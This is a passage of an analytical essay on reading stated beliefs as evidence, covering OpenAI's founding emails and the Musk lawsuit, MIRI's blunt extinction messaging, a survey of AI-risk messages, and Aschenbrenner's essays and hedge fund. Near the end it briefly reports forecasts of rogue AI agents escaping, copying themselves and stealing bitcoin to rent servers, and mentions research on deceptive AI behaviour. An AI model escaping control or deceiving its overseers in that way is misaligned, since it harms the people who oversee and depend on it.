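In its defence, OpenAI says its founders changed their minds about the non-profit after realising in early 2017 that they would need billions of dollars a year, far more than they thought a non-profit could raise. The emails support this. In June 2017 Sutskever reported that the smallest computing cluster that could compete had become 10 to 100 times larger. A month later he asked to increase OpenAI's graphics processors from 600 to 5,000 as soon as possible. Brockman wrote in July that he and Sutskever agreed with Musk that a non-profit had been right early on but might not be any longer.

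Musk's support for the non-profit structure was uncertain from the start. In November 2015 he suggested "a standard C corp with a parallel nonprofit" (a C corp is an ordinary American company). Less than three weeks later he drafted the sentence in which the founders say that "the goal and the structure are right". He may have changed his mind, or put his doubts aside for the announcement.

The founders then fell out over who would control the for-profit. Musk asked for more than half the shares and for initial control, which he said would soon be diluted. On 20 September 2017, Sutskever and Brockman emailed him and Altman to say they feared Musk could end up with absolute power over artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work. They asked Altman whether AGI was truly his main motivation, because his stated reasons for wanting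 to be chief executive had changed. They admitted that the prospect of a financial return in two or three years had been driving their own decisions, and added: "We did not speak our full truth during the negotiation."

That admission is a good example of a statement against interest, since Sutskever and Brockman made it to the two partners they were afraid of losing. It also makes their emails from earlier that summer less reliable. They said they had kept their concerns to themselves for fear of damaging the relationship, so even their private messages had left out things their readers would not have liked.

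Musk answered nine minutes later that he would stop funding OpenAI until the others firmly committed to staying. He told them to either leave or continue as a non-profit. Altman replied the next morning that he remained enthusiastic about the non-profit. Shivon Zilis, an adviser who carried messages between them, reported that Brockman and Sutskever also wanted to keep the non-profit. They might have said this whether or not they believed it, because Musk had just threatened to withdraw his money. By March 2018 Altman was designing an investment with returns capped at 50 times the stake. This does not prove the assurances were false when they gave them. Brockman was still telling Musk in January that OpenAI should try its best to remain a non-profit, but he also reported that potential backers were much keener to invest than to donate.

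Employees limited what the founders could do, because OpenAI had recruited them with its public promise and they could leave if it broke that promise. Zilis wrote in September 2017 that almost everyone at the laboratory knew the for-profit plan was off, and that Altman was unhappy about how much Brockman and Sutskever had been telling the team. In January 2018, when the founders were considering raising money by selling a digital currency, Altman consulted some of the safety staff, found they had many concerns, and told Musk that the team's agreement was really important.

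OpenAI announced a capped-profit company in March 2019. In the draft announcement that Altman sent Musk, OpenAI said it had considered becoming a for-profit but feared this would mean giving up its mission. The draft omitted that the founders had spent months negotiating a for-profit with Musk before the talks collapsed over control. OpenAI could fairly reply that one man's control was the threat to its mission, as Sutskever and Brockman had argued at the time. After Musk sued, OpenAI published a timeline of the dispute that included his demands for majority equity and absolute control.

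### The 2018 Charter

By then OpenAI had corrected its main omission about openness. OpenAI wrote in its April 2018 Charter that it was publishing most of its AI research but expected "safety and security concerns" to reduce this in the future. Readers of the Charter could learn roughly what Sutskever had told Musk two years earlier, except for the remark about recruitment.

Competition may have been another reason to publish less. In January 2018 Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI who had moved to Tesla, warned Musk that by doing research in the open, a lab that could not seriously compete with Google might be helping it "for free". Musk forwarded this to Brockman and Sutskever and called it exactly right. No one in the released emails connects the argument to the Charter, so it is only a guess that the founders presented a commercial worry as a safety one.

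The same week, Brockman told Musk that "we don't encourage paper writing", although OpenAI had promised in 2015 to strongly encourage it. He was explaining to Musk, an impatient donor, why the lab had so few conference papers, and the promise had also covered blog posts and code. But a researcher who had joined OpenAI to publish papers would have wanted to know that it didn't encourage writing them.

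In the Charter's most unusual promise, OpenAI said it would stop competing with any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI first, and would start assisting it. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years. Brockman had expressed the underlying belief to Musk that January, writing that "it doesn't matter who wins if everyone dies". In the same passage he called the moral high ground OpenAI's "biggest tool" and said OpenAI needed to communicate that it was unwilling to race. He probably believed what he wrote, and he also saw its value as publicity.

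The promise committed OpenAI to little, because OpenAI itself would judge whether a rival was close enough and safe enough. It looks like a stronger commitment in the 2019 draft, where OpenAI says that investors must sign agreements putting the Charter ahead of their returns, even if they lose their whole stake. This requirement would be a statement against interest if investors disliked it, but Altman told Musk that potential investors seemed to like the structure. OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* later cited the promise as a safeguard against racing. By April 2026 the company had dropped it from its principles (Euronews, 2026), but that is only weak evidence about whether the founders meant it in 2018.

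### Emails chosen by litigants

OpenAI released its first batch of emails in a March 2024 post to show that Musk had always understood the plan. The post's main text quoted Sutskever's email up to "not share the science", leaving out the words about recruitment that came next. OpenAI included the full email with the post, but Fortune's *OpenAI emails show Elon Musk backed plans to become for-profit business* (2024) quoted only the shortened version. OpenAI's defence that "open" meant shared benefits fits what Sutskever wrote, but it does not address the complaint that the founders let recruits think openness was a principle when it was partly a way of hiring them.

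Musk's lawyers had their own purposes in choosing which emails to release, and many of the published messages are partly blacked out. Phone calls and meetings are missing too. In December 2018 Altman offered to talk to Musk about fundraising and hardware but said he would "prefer not to put either of those in email". The remark about recruitment is easier to trust than most of the record because it helps neither side. It makes OpenAI's openness look tactical, and Musk had agreed to it.

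The courts have not settled what the founders believed. Law360's *Musk Fails To Block OpenAI From Turning Into For-Profit Entity* reports that Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers called the emails "highly suggestive" in an early ruling, but thought it a toss-up whether Musk's donations had created a charitable trust. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Microsoft Lose Last Chance to Avoid Trial With Musk* reports Musk's claim that he gave the money on condition that OpenAI be open source and remain a non-profit. His "Yup" is evidence against the open-source condition, and his part in the 2017 negotiations is evidence against the non-profit one.

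Mealey's *2 Fraud Claims Dropped From Upcoming Musk-OpenAI Trial* (2026) reported that Musk dropped his claims of fraud and constructive fraud shortly before the trial. The fraud claim was the most likely to depend on whether the founders had knowingly deceived him. In May 2026 an advisory jury found that he had sued too late on the claims that remained, and the judge adopted its verdict. Mondaq's *AI世纪诉讼未完待续*, a Chinese-language review of the case, explains that the verdict form required jurors to stop once they had reached that conclusion, so they never considered whether OpenAI had betrayed its founding mission. Musk said he would appeal but had not done so when that review appeared. His remaining claims in California are mostly about competition. So is a separate case, which will go to trial in Texas in March 2027, according to Infobae's *Un juez fijó para marzo el juicio de las empresas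 de Musk* (2026).

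## MIRI's policy of candour with policymakers

OpenAI's founders shared their reservations about openness with one another but left them out of their announcement. MIRI, by contrast, claims to tell officials exactly what it believes, however strange it sounds to them. It announced this policy on 29 May 2024 in a post about its communications strategy (MIRI, 2024). Gretta Duleba, its communications manager, wrote the post, according to *MIRI's June 2024 Newsletter* (Harlan, 2024).

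The post is openly a plan to persuade. MIRI wants to convince the major powers to shut down development of the most advanced AI systems worldwide, because it thinks nothing less will prevent AI from destroying humanity. Until governments agree, it asks them and the laboratories to build an "off-switch", the legal and technical arrangements needed to halt dangerous AI work quickly if they decide to.

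MIRI writes mainly for policymakers and their staff. Duleba also wants to reach the advisers they trust, especially those with national security experience, and the general public, since elected officials like to please their constituents. She includes technical experts because they can hold MIRI's arguments to a high standard.

### Why MIRI refuses to soften its message

Duleba argues for bluntness because she expects political compromise to make most bills meant to keep humanity alive ineffective. Legislators form coalitions by each giving up a little of what they want. A campaign for lower taxes still benefits if it gets half the cut it asked for, but MIRI thinks everyone would still die if it got half a shutdown. So it wants legislators to understand that building misaligned superhuman AI (AI with goals its makers did not intend) "will kill everyone, including their children". It believes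 they will pass and enforce strong enough laws only if they understand this.

She adds that audiences recognise manipulation and have grown numb to it, and that plenty of other organisations already take the diplomatic approach. Several people had advised her to voice only opinions that officials consider respectable, and to build up credibility rather than lose it by being weird. She declined, accepting that some officials might take MIRI less seriously or stop inviting it for a while.

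Mitch, a former English teacher who joined MIRI, turned the policy into a list of rules in *Communications in Hard Mode (My new job at MIRI)*. One rule forbids haggling, so MIRI may ask for an international halt that might last decades only because it thinks nothing less will do, and never in the hope of settling for milder regulation. Another forbids hiding its real aims. Mitch worries that readers won't recognise that MIRI follows these rules. If he writes engagingly, they may assume he is selling something and discount what he says.

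They would have some reason to. A promise to be candid is cheap talk, since a dishonest campaigner would make it just as readily.

Duleba's remark about other organisations is more useful, if it is true. She writes that many people at the diplomatic ones agree with MIRI in private but water down the message in public. Suppose a reader starts with a probability of 0.5 that an institute's staff expect AI to kill everyone, and then reads its report to Congress, which covers only bioweapons. Assume that staff who didn't expect this would write such a report with probability 0.9. If staff who did expect it would write one with probability only 0.2, the reader's estimate should fall to 0.18. If Duleba is right and that probability is 0.7, the estimate should fall only to 0.44. She names nobody, though, and a campaigner with an unpopular view has an obvious reason to claim that others secretly share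 it.

### The argument over tone

MIRI also posted the strategy on LessWrong, a web forum where many people worried about AI discuss it. One commenter asked why being outspoken would work better than being careful what you say, as experts usually advise. MIRI answered that most people recognise political speech and automatically discount it, and that speaking differently might avoid this. The commenter replied that the experts presumably know this too and still recommend care. Blunt talk might lead officials to ignore MIRI, cause a backlash or turn AI risk into a partisan issue.

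Someone replying on MIRI's side asked for the name of an expert who thought the strategy was wrong for this problem. Slowly building connections suits some goals, but MIRI thinks survival requires several countries to take drastic action unusually fast. The commenter had no particular expert in mind, but considered a high-risk approach unwise because they expected advanced AI to arrive later than MIRI does, thought catastrophe less likely, and had more faith in forceful government intervention.

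An example with invented numbers shows why those beliefs matter for tone. Suppose a blunt campaign has a 5 percent chance of winning a worldwide halt and a 20 percent chance of winning moderate regulation instead, while a careful campaign has chances of 1 and 50 percent. Someone who thinks only a halt can save anyone should choose the blunt campaign. Someone who thinks moderate regulation would be enough half the time should choose the careful one, which gives a 26 percent chance of survival, compared with 15 percent for the blunt one. They choose different tones because they disagree about how much regulation it takes to survive.

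Other critics were harsher. One wrote that the public would group MIRI with doomsday cults, and that everybody else plays the political game because nothing else works. The commenter advised MIRI to reframe its argument around things people already dislike about AI, such as the threat to their jobs.

Another commenter thought the AI policy world had made the opposite mistake. In this person's experience, many American policymakers have heard that they should fear AI because of bioweapons, but have not heard clear arguments about misalignment or AI takeover. That fits Duleba's claim about watered-down messages, though it is one person's impression. The same commenter doubted that MIRI's work would reach national security officials at all, and asked how MIRI would learn what confused them. Duleba said her team was recruiting test readers from the right audiences, and left other questions to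 MIRI's governance researchers. She politely declined to give more detail when pressed. She also refused to announce deadlines, because she thought people are more likely to finish big projects if they haven't publicly promised dates.

### Does MIRI believe that everyone will die?

The longest argument in the replies was about the word "everyone". One commenter, who works full-time on reducing AI risk, thought there was less than a 50 percent chance that an AI takeover would kill literally all humans. The commenter reasoned that a superintelligence might need less than a millionth of its resources to keep people alive, and might do so if it cared about them even slightly or could gain something by trade. The commenter also argued that Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's best-known thinkers, didn't really believe that literally everyone would die, because both had allowed for odd exceptions,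 such as an AI storing scans of human brains and later selling them to aliens.

Duleba replied that policymakers would hardly find this reassuring, and that going into it "doesn't feel like a useful way to spend weirdness points". Someone pointed out that her own post had rejected the advice to save such points. In this small case, like the diplomatic organisations, she left out something she thought would distract her readers.

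A MIRI colleague offered a better defence. The colleague would not be comfortable saying that AI will kill everyone if there were even a 10 percent chance that some humans would survive in a small corner of the universe, but thought the real chance was far lower. If MIRI came to expect survivors, the colleague would want it to change its message, even if the new one were less forceful.

The same colleague volunteered that they sometimes leave something out. On philosophical reflection, they think losing nearly all the value of the distant future would be the greatest loss, worse even than the deaths of everyone alive today. They mention this fairly regularly in public but don't always fit it into a one-minute pitch. This omission resembles the AI Futures Project's decision to move the galaxies out of the main text of Plan A, except that the colleague seems to care a great deal about both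 losses.

"Everyone will die" therefore works like the word "high" in the model of Hall and her committee. The critic would accept the statement as honest from anyone who put the chance of extinction above 75 percent, and the MIRI colleague's threshold was apparently above 90. A policymaker who hears it can infer that the speaker thinks extinction is very likely, but not whether the speaker puts the chance at 80 percent or 99.

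The phrase "we believe" also hides differences of opinion within MIRI. The colleague thought that some people there put a significantly lower probability on catastrophe and would not use such language. In autumn 2023, MIRI asked most of its researchers how many years away artificial general intelligence was. The median answer was 9 years and the mean was 14.6, with one researcher answering 52.

### What changes between MIRI's texts

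The strategy post describes how MIRI will talk to policymakers, but Duleba wrote it for supporters, whom she asks for job applications and donations. Four months earlier, in the *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update*, MIRI's chief executive, Malo Bourgon, had told readers who already knew the subject that policy efforts of this kind "seem very unlikely to save us", although every other plan he knew of seemed even less likely to succeed. Duleba linked to Bourgon's post but left this assessment out. When a commenter complained that a long shot is a very different strategy from one its authors expect to work, she replied that "we mostly just expect to die" and agreed that she should perhaps have repeated Bourgon's assessment.

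She also omitted what Yudkowsky and Soares would do with the time a halt would provide. They want people to make themselves more intelligent, for instance by copying human minds into computers, and then have these smarter people work out how to make superintelligence safe. Bourgon's post included this plan, and Duleba brought up human enhancement herself when a commenter asked what a halt was for. A legislator who would support a halt might lose interest on hearing about uploaded minds.

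The public got a shorter message. Yudkowsky and Soares called their 2025 book for general readers *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The word "anyone" matters for policy because it implies that superintelligence would not be safe in any country's hands. Before the book came out, Duleba announced that a popular book would have to leave out nuance and complexity, and planned a detailed online reference to hold them. As with Plan A, people who read only the main text miss the qualifications, but MIRI did not plan to hide them.

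People can also understand the slogan differently. A commenter on Mitch's post argued that saying "if we build it we all die" exaggerates what anyone knows about how hard AI will be to control, and so damages MIRI's credibility. Dario Amodei of Anthropic has likewise criticised "doomerism". A MIRI employee, speaking only for themselves, replied that the claim could be true even if control isn't hard, because companies are on course to build superintelligence before they have solved the problem. On that reading, the slogan is partly a forecast of how companies will behave, and someone could accept it while thinking that a few more years of work would make AI safe.

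MIRI's governance researchers write more cautiously than Duleba, who had written that misaligned superhuman AI will kill everyone. In their draft international agreement, Scher and colleagues attribute the claim of danger to "many experts" and list a risk of extinction beside geopolitical instability and misuse by malicious actors. Another MIRI governance report, *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), warns that failing to solve safety problems in time "could lead to" extinction. Someone who read only the governance papers might guess that MIRI puts the chance of extinction at 20 percent.

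The governance researchers may be less certain than Yudkowsky, or may just be following the conventions of research papers. They may also have judged that officials would accept a risk more easily than a certainty, which would be the kind of softening that Duleba rejected. The wording fits all three explanations. The researchers probably didn't add the other dangers on their list to appeal to officials, since Bourgon had already told MIRI's supporters that a halt should last until malicious actors could not get hold of the technology.

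MIRI did not scale back its demand when addressing officials. Scher and colleagues ask the United States and China to lead a coalition that would limit the scale of AI training and prohibit research that advances towards superintelligence, with checks on compliance because the parties don't trust each other. They admit that the political will does not yet exist. They would let people keep using today's safe AI, and would end the halt once development could proceed without the risks they describe. Duleba and Bourgon likewise say it would be a tragedy never to build superintelligence.

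This consistency is good evidence that MIRI wants what it asks for. A group that secretly hoped for modest regulation might demand a worldwide halt from officials as an opening bid, but it would have no reason to bargain with its own supporters. Bourgon described the same objective to MIRI's supporters and gave them reasons to doubt that MIRI would achieve it.

### Evidence on the pressure to tailor

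Many campaigners who share MIRI's fears think it has chosen the wrong message. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, compared messages about AI risk and concluded that campaigns should talk about jobs and children instead of extinction. Trippenbach and Scala work at the Seismic Foundation, and their co-authors work at Blue State and the Centre for Future Generations. They say that early warnings of mortal danger moved them to act, and the policies they want are also meant to reduce catastrophic risks.

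They surveyed 1,063 people in the United States online on 20 and 21 October 2025, and weighted the sample by gender, age, region, education and 2024 presidential vote. They wrote 18 messages, three on each of six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction. Each respondent answered 15 questions. Each question showed four random messages, and the respondent chose the ones most and least likely to make them act, for example by signing a petition. On average, each respondent saw each message about three times.

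Messages about jobs ranked first. Messages about children also did well, and their scores varied least from one wording to another. Weapons of mass destruction did moderately well, while respondents more often picked messages on inequality, mental health and existential risk as the least persuasive. Existential risk had the lowest average score. The paper's abstract calls it the worst theme "across all demographics", but in the detailed results it came last or second to last in most groups, and fourth out of six among people aged 18 to 24.

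A test like this ranks messages against one another without showing how well any of them works, since one of the six themes would come last even if all six could persuade people to sign petitions. Trippenbach and colleagues cite polls in which about 60 percent of people say they are concerned about losing control of AI, and note from focus groups that people who worry about their jobs rarely connect the worry to political action. They also acknowledge testing only a few of the many possible messages. Their respondents were members of the public reacting to a sentence or so, whereas MIRI most wants to reach policymakers and their staff, who can hear a longer argument and ask questions.

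Still, the results show why a campaigner who fears extinction might never mention it. The paper recommends reframing in almost the sense defined earlier. Campaigners would build support around harms that already worry people and link those harms to measures that could also guard against catastrophe, such as safety testing before release, independent audits and legal liability. If a charity following this advice published a plan about chatbots and teenage suicide, its silence about extinction would be very weak evidence of what its staff believe.

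Duleba would probably object to the policies as much as to the message, because audits and liability rules fall well short of a worldwide shutdown. Trippenbach and colleagues concede that their own approach might stall at shallow measures such as age limits on chatbots. They think public pressure for modest laws can lead to stronger ones, while MIRI expects compromise to produce laws too weak to matter. Both sides take the risk of extinction seriously, but a reader who compared a campaign about children's safety with MIRI's book would probably think they disagreed about whether AI could kill everyone.

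### ControlAI's briefings

ControlAI has tried the extinction message on legislators. García Martínez briefed about seventy UK parliamentarians, and around two dozen signed ControlAI's statement, so the advisers who had told her team to expect no signatures were wrong.

The signatures are much weaker evidence that bluntness works better than tact. García Martínez met only lawmakers who agreed to see her, and they were probably more receptive than their colleagues. If ControlAI had approached 700 parliamentarians to get 70 meetings, two dozen signatures would be about 3 percent of the total. Nobody gave a comparable group of lawmakers a gentler pitch, so it might have won more signatures or fewer. Signing a statement is also far less politically risky than voting for a law that a large industry opposes. ControlAI ran the briefings, reported the results itself and had a reason to impress its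 supporters, although signatures are easier to verify than changes of mind.

García Martínez's experience is compatible with the results of the message test. The survey respondents had to choose between extinction and other worries, while the lawmakers could sign her statement without giving up any other cause. The lawmakers could also question her in a meeting and take reassurance from her list of eminent signatories. An alarming message could easily do badly with the respondents and well with the lawmakers.

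### Advocacy that reports belief

Duleba defends candour mainly as a tactic, writing that MIRI communicates as it does because "we think it has the best chance of real success". Bourgon goes a little further and calls honesty a good default, but neither promises to stay blunt if bluntness fails. A reader could reasonably conclude that MIRI's texts are advocacy throughout and give them little weight as evidence of what MIRI believes.

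That conclusion would be a mistake, because the discount should depend on whether an organisation without MIRI's beliefs would have published the same things. Bourgon told supporters that MIRI began in 2000 by trying to speed up the arrival of superhuman AI, and that Yudkowsky later decided he had been completely wrong to assume that a more intelligent AI would be more moral. He quoted Soares as saying that the research programme MIRI began in 2017 had "largely failed". Duleba called MIRI's policy proposals "an incredible longshot" in the replies to a post announcing its first fundraising drive in five years. These admissions would embarrass most organisations asking for money. They may have harmed MIRI less, since its supporters are used to grim news and some may admire MIRI for delivering it.

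Suppose an organisation would publish all this with probability 0.8 if it believed extinction likely, and with probability 0.1 if it didn't, perhaps because alarm attracts donors. A reader who was 50 percent sure beforehand that MIRI believes its central claim should then be 89 percent sure. For the sentence against a moratorium, written for security officials, the figure was only 60 percent. Both texts are advocacy, so a reader can't work out how far to discount a plan just from knowing that it is advocacy.

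## Situational Awareness: one author writing for security officials and investors

Leopold Aschenbrenner wrote *Situational Awareness*, an essay series published on 4 June 2024, for both security officials and investors, whereas MIRI uses separate texts to ask officials and its own supporters for the same thing. He told officials that they would soon have to take charge of superintelligence, and told investors that companies would spend trillions of dollars building it. Within months he had opened a hedge fund named after the essays, so readers can compare what he wrote with what the fund bought and with what he later told its investors.

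### From trend lines to a government project

Aschenbrenner (2024) starts from two trends, which he measures in orders of magnitude, or tenfold increases. The computing power that companies use to train their largest AI systems was growing by about half an order of magnitude a year, or slightly more than threefold, and better algorithms were adding about as much again. Together these multiply effective computing power by ten each year and by 10,000 over four years. He also expects gains from "unhobbling", his word for changes that turn a chatbot into an agent that can carry out long tasks. He compares OpenAI's GPT-2 to a preschooler and its GPT-4 to a smart high-school student, and expects another jump of that size by 2027. That would bring AGI, which he imagines as a remote worker that a company could hire.

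The AGI systems would then do AI research. In *Situational Awareness* he estimates that hundreds of millions of them could compress a decade of algorithmic progress into a year or less. A decade of progress at half an order of magnitude a year is a 100,000-fold improvement, so he thinks superintelligence would follow AGI quickly. Whoever had it would gain a decisive economic and military advantage.

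Situational Awareness warns of two dangers. The first is poor security at American laboratories, which it accuses of handing the key secrets of AGI to the Chinese Communist Party (CCP) "on a silver platter". The second is that nobody knows how to control AI systems much smarter than people. It calls this problem solvable, but warns that things could easily go wrong during a rapid intelligence explosion.

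In the chapter *IV. The Project*, he concludes that the US government will have some form of AGI project by 2027 or 2028. He expects that Congress will appropriate trillions for chips and power, the leading laboratories will "voluntarily" merge (the quotation marks are his), and a few hundred researchers will move to a secure location. He doesn't think this requires nationalisation. The laboratories might work for the Department of Defense as Boeing and Lockheed Martin do.

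Aschenbrenner gives several reasons why companies can't manage superintelligence alone. A private firm probably could not keep out Chinese spies who made stealing its models their top priority. A chief executive who alone controlled superintelligence might be able to overthrow the government. Competing laboratories might race through the intelligence explosion, when it would be wiser to "spend some of our lead" on safety. Only the United States could stop other states and terrorist groups from using superintelligence to hold the world hostage.

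A reader can accept the early steps of this argument and reject the last. Kannegieter (2024), writing in the national security outlet Lawfare, objected to the first step because he thought the case for imminent AGI relied on assumptions that needed more scrutiny. In *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, Dubach points out that the case for a government takeover depends on rapid gains in capability, decisive military stakes and AI that stays controllable. If each of these had a 70 percent chance of being true, independently of the others, the chance of all three being true would be only about 34 percent.

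### Passages for officials and passages for investors

Aschenbrenner writes some passages in terms familiar to Washington's security officials. He predicts that the leak of AGI breakthroughs to the CCP will be the national security establishment's "single greatest regret before the decade is out", according to Axios' *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* (2024). He compares the Project to building the atomic bomb and asks readers to imagine Elon Musk in command of the nuclear arsenal. He also presents AI safety partly as a matter of espionage. If China has already stolen a private laboratory's model, he argues, the laboratory's safety precautions "won't even matter", because everyone will depend on the precautions China takes.

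Other passages would interest someone choosing shares. He expected the first corporate bond sale of many hundreds of billions of dollars, and companies worth $10 trillion. AI Law Wiki's *Situational Awareness* lists his figures for yearly investment in AI: about $500 billion in 2026, $2 trillion in 2028 and $8 trillion in 2030, by which time American electricity production would need to double. In his introduction he complained that analysts of Nvidia, the leading AI chipmaker, thought 2024 might be close to the peak. Officials didn't need to know that, but investors could conclude from it that the shares were too cheap.

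A few passages suit both security officials and investors. Aschenbrenner recalls that in early 2020 he could see the pandemic coming and "all I could do was buy masks and short the market" (bet that share prices would fall). He tells the story to show that governments react late and then dramatically, but an investor could also read it as a reason to trust his judgment.

Farrell and Gibbons showed that having two audiences can make an author more honest, but only when the audiences want to hear different things. An early date for AGI strengthened both the case for government action and the case for buying AI shares, so neither audience gave Aschenbrenner a reason to choose a later one. But people who own part of an AI laboratory would probably not welcome the Project, in which the government would move the laboratory's researchers to a guarded site and direct their work. His prediction of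 the Project looks like a statement against interest, because he was about to manage investors' money.

The plan went less against Aschenbrenner's interest than it might seem, because trillions of public dollars for chips and power would benefit his fund, which held shares in power and computing companies. He also reassured readers who feared for profits by pointing to Boeing, which built bombers for the military and then used the technology in the 707 airliner. He expected AI companies to have a similar civilian future once the emergency had passed.

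### The interview and the fund

Patel's *Leopold Aschenbrenner*, a podcast interview of about four and a half hours, came out on the same day as the essay. Patel introduced Aschenbrenner as a friend who was launching an investment firm, and named its first backers: Patrick and John Collison, founders of the payments company Stripe, and the investors Nat Friedman and Daniel Gross. Listeners therefore knew within the first minute that Aschenbrenner had a financial interest in AI.

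In the interview Aschenbrenner used the same trend lines but was a little less definite about dates. He guessed that "true AGI" would need a training cluster drawing 10 gigawatts, which he expected in 2028 or perhaps sooner. He said that teaching models to plan and correct their own errors might take six months to three years. He also spelled out his commercial reasoning. If a third of Microsoft Office's about 300 million subscribers paid $100 a month for an AI assistant, that alone would bring in more than $100 billion a year.

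The interview is weak outside evidence because a friend was helping him publicise the essay to a technical audience that would like much of it. His investments are better evidence. Fortune's *The AI investing boom gets its posterboy* (2025) reports that an investor asked him why he wanted a hedge fund when a venture capital firm seemed the obvious choice. He answered that AGI would affect the global economy so much that he could fully profit from it only in the most liquid markets.

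The fund invested in what the essay had said would be scarce. At the end of March 2026, its largest disclosed shareholding was Bloom Energy, which makes power equipment, and it also held shares in companies that rent out computing power and in several bitcoin miners, according to the Situational Awareness LP 13F tracker's *New Situational Awareness LP 13F filing* (2026). At the same date it held $8.46 billion of positions against chipmakers, according to Bankless' *Leopold Aschenbrenner's 'Situational Awareness' Files 13F Quarterly Investment Disclosure*, so it was not simply betting that everything connected with AI would rise.

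It also bet against software companies, because Aschenbrenner thought AI would reduce their profits. In the interview two years earlier, he had said he was "so bearish on the wrapper companies", firms that build products on top of other companies' models. He said they were "betting on stagnation" and that better agents would make their work pointless. His holdings fit what he had told Patel quite closely.

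The fund gained 439 percent in the first half of 2026 and reached about $40 billion. It had borrowed heavily, and in July the shares it owned fell sharply while the software shares it had bet against rose. AI World's *The big AI short that broke Situational Awareness* (2026) reports that three banks demanded collateral the fund could not produce, and that it then sold much of its portfolio to Ken Griffin's firm Citadel in one trade. The fund lost 67 percent that month.

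This loss is not much evidence against his forecasts, because a memory-chip maker's share price can halve while AI models improve on schedule. It also doesn't suggest that he was pretending to believe them, since someone who was pretending would have had less reason to borrow so much.

### What a bet on AI is evidence of

Residual Research's *Inside Situational Awareness LP's Q4 2025 13F* says Aschenbrenner has reportedly invested nearly all his net worth in the fund. If so, the bet is a costly signal, since someone who expected slow progress would expect to lose the money. But a bet can be strong evidence that a writer holds one belief without being evidence that he holds another from the same essay.

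Suppose an investment will be worth ten times its price if AI advances quickly, and nothing if it doesn't, while cash keeps its value. An investor who wants the highest average return and expects to survive either way should buy if she thinks fast progress is more than 10 percent likely. If she bets nearly everything she owns, she probably thinks it is much likelier than that, since most people fear ruin.

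Suppose she puts the chance of fast progress at 50 percent but thinks it might kill everyone, in which case her money would be worthless to her. The investment still beats cash as long as she thinks humanity's chance of surviving fast progress is above 11 percent. Someone who puts the chance of survival at 95 percent would therefore make the same purchase as someone who puts it at 50, and nobody could tell from the purchase which of them thought alignment was solvable.

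The purchase is no more informative about whether Aschenbrenner expected the Project. Someone who expected private laboratories to remain independent would buy the same power and memory companies as someone who expected the government to take over. A large stake in a laboratory might even be slight evidence against a belief in state control, because shareholders could lose from such control. But Aschenbrenner had predicted something like defence contracting, and defence contractors such as Lockheed Martin have shareholders, so he could hold such a stake and still expect the Project.

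The bet is good evidence that he expected an AI boom, but weaker evidence that he expected superintelligence by a particular year. Most of his holdings would also pay off if companies spent heavily on AI without reaching AGI, or if other investors merely came to believe in it. His savings in 2024 were also probably small compared with what he could earn by managing other people's money, since he was in his early twenties and OpenAI had just fired him. If he left his gains in the fund, he had far more at stake by June 2026.

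### The letter of November 2026

On 24 November 2026, Aschenbrenner sent his investors a 167-page letter, which soon leaked. He told them the fund had lost 65 percent after fees in the third quarter but was still up 88.5 percent for the year to September. Sen reports in *Situational Awareness Lost 65% in Q3* that Aschenbrenner was also trying to reassure investors and banks about his risk controls and exploring new outside funding.

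These readers gave him every reason to sound confident. He wrote that current opportunities offered "the highest potential return we have seen in the lifetime of the fund". Freedom Bunker's *How Merciless The Market Is* (2026), a hostile account, notes that in a letter of 24 July he had called it a particularly good time to add money. By his own later figures, the fund had already lost 31 percent that month before fees, and the forced sale came within a week. He may well have believed his advice both times, but he seems to recommend buying whether the fund is about to collapse or has just survived, so an investor who knew of the July letter would learn little from the November one.

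His admissions are a little more informative. He wrote that the fund itself "should never have been at risk" and took responsibility for how he had built it. But investors could see their losses, so he could hardly have left them out. He also blamed borrowing rather than his forecasts, the explanation most likely to keep a client who still believes in AI.

The fullest account of those forecasts, Freedom Bunker's *After Losing 65%, Leopold Aschenbrenner Pens 167-Page Letter Predicting Worthless Nvidia* (2026), is as hostile as the other one. The table compares the forecasts with the essay.

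| Subject | Essay, June 2024 | Letter, November 2026, according to the press |
|---|---|---|
| Timing | AGI by about 2027, superintelligence soon after | Superhuman AI researchers by the end of 2027, superintelligence in 2028 |
| AI doing AI research | Takes off once AGI exists | Has already raised the pace of progress to between 1.5 and 2 times what it was |
| Government | Directs a national AGI project by 2027 or 2028 | May restrict AI, with a 10 percent chance that it shuts AI down after a catastrophe |
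| Chinese espionage | Almost enough by itself to justify the project | Unclear |
| Control of AI | Unsolved but solvable, and failure could be catastrophic | A reasonable chance that swarms of rogue agents escape and copy themselves in 2027 |

He has kept his timeline almost exactly. This is stronger evidence of belief than the original forecast was, because in 2024 he had three years before anyone could prove him wrong about 2027, and now he has about one. He has also added predictions that readers can soon check, such as that Claude will have automated 95 percent of Anthropic's research and development by November 2027. But a manager who needs money this winter may not worry much about his reputation a year later.

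In 2024 Aschenbrenner expected the government to build superintelligence or to command those who did, but in the letter, at least in the published accounts, it appears as a risk to share prices. He thinks stocks could fall 80 percent if the government shuts AI down, so a 10 percent chance of a shutdown takes 8 percent off their expected value. He thinks milder regulation would still leave AI shares underpriced. He expects next year to bring three years' worth of progress, and even if regulation cut that to two, he thinks the market is pricing in less than one.

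This doesn't prove that he has dropped the Project. Financial journalists picked out the forecasts that could move share prices, and a few articles can't cover all 167 pages. Vesti.bg's *Изтекло писмо за ИИ* reports that national security and a Cold War-like contest with China are central to the letter. No other account confirms this, and the forecasts it lists are milder than those in the others, so it is unsafe to rely on.

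If Aschenbrenner did leave the Project out, the omission would reveal more about his beliefs than silence on alignment would. Investors who have just lost money don't expect an essay on how to control superintelligence, but they would want to know if the government was about to take control of a company that was one of the fund's largest holdings. Hindustan Times' *Leopold Aschenbrenner's letter is wacky—and important* also raises this problem, arguing that if one firm came to dominate the economy, the state would surely end up dominating the firm. Aschenbrenner himself made a similar argument in 2024.

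The press accounts don't make clear whether Aschenbrenner has become more worried about alignment. In the essay he wrote that he was "not a doomer", but called failure potentially catastrophic. In the letter he sees a reasonable chance that agents will escape and thinks a catastrophe might lead to a ban. Dubach thinks that research on deceptive behaviour in AI systems has weakened the optimism of 2024. Aschenbrenner may agree, but he can predict that some agents will steal bitcoin to rent servers and still think people will solve the larger problem.

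### His interests

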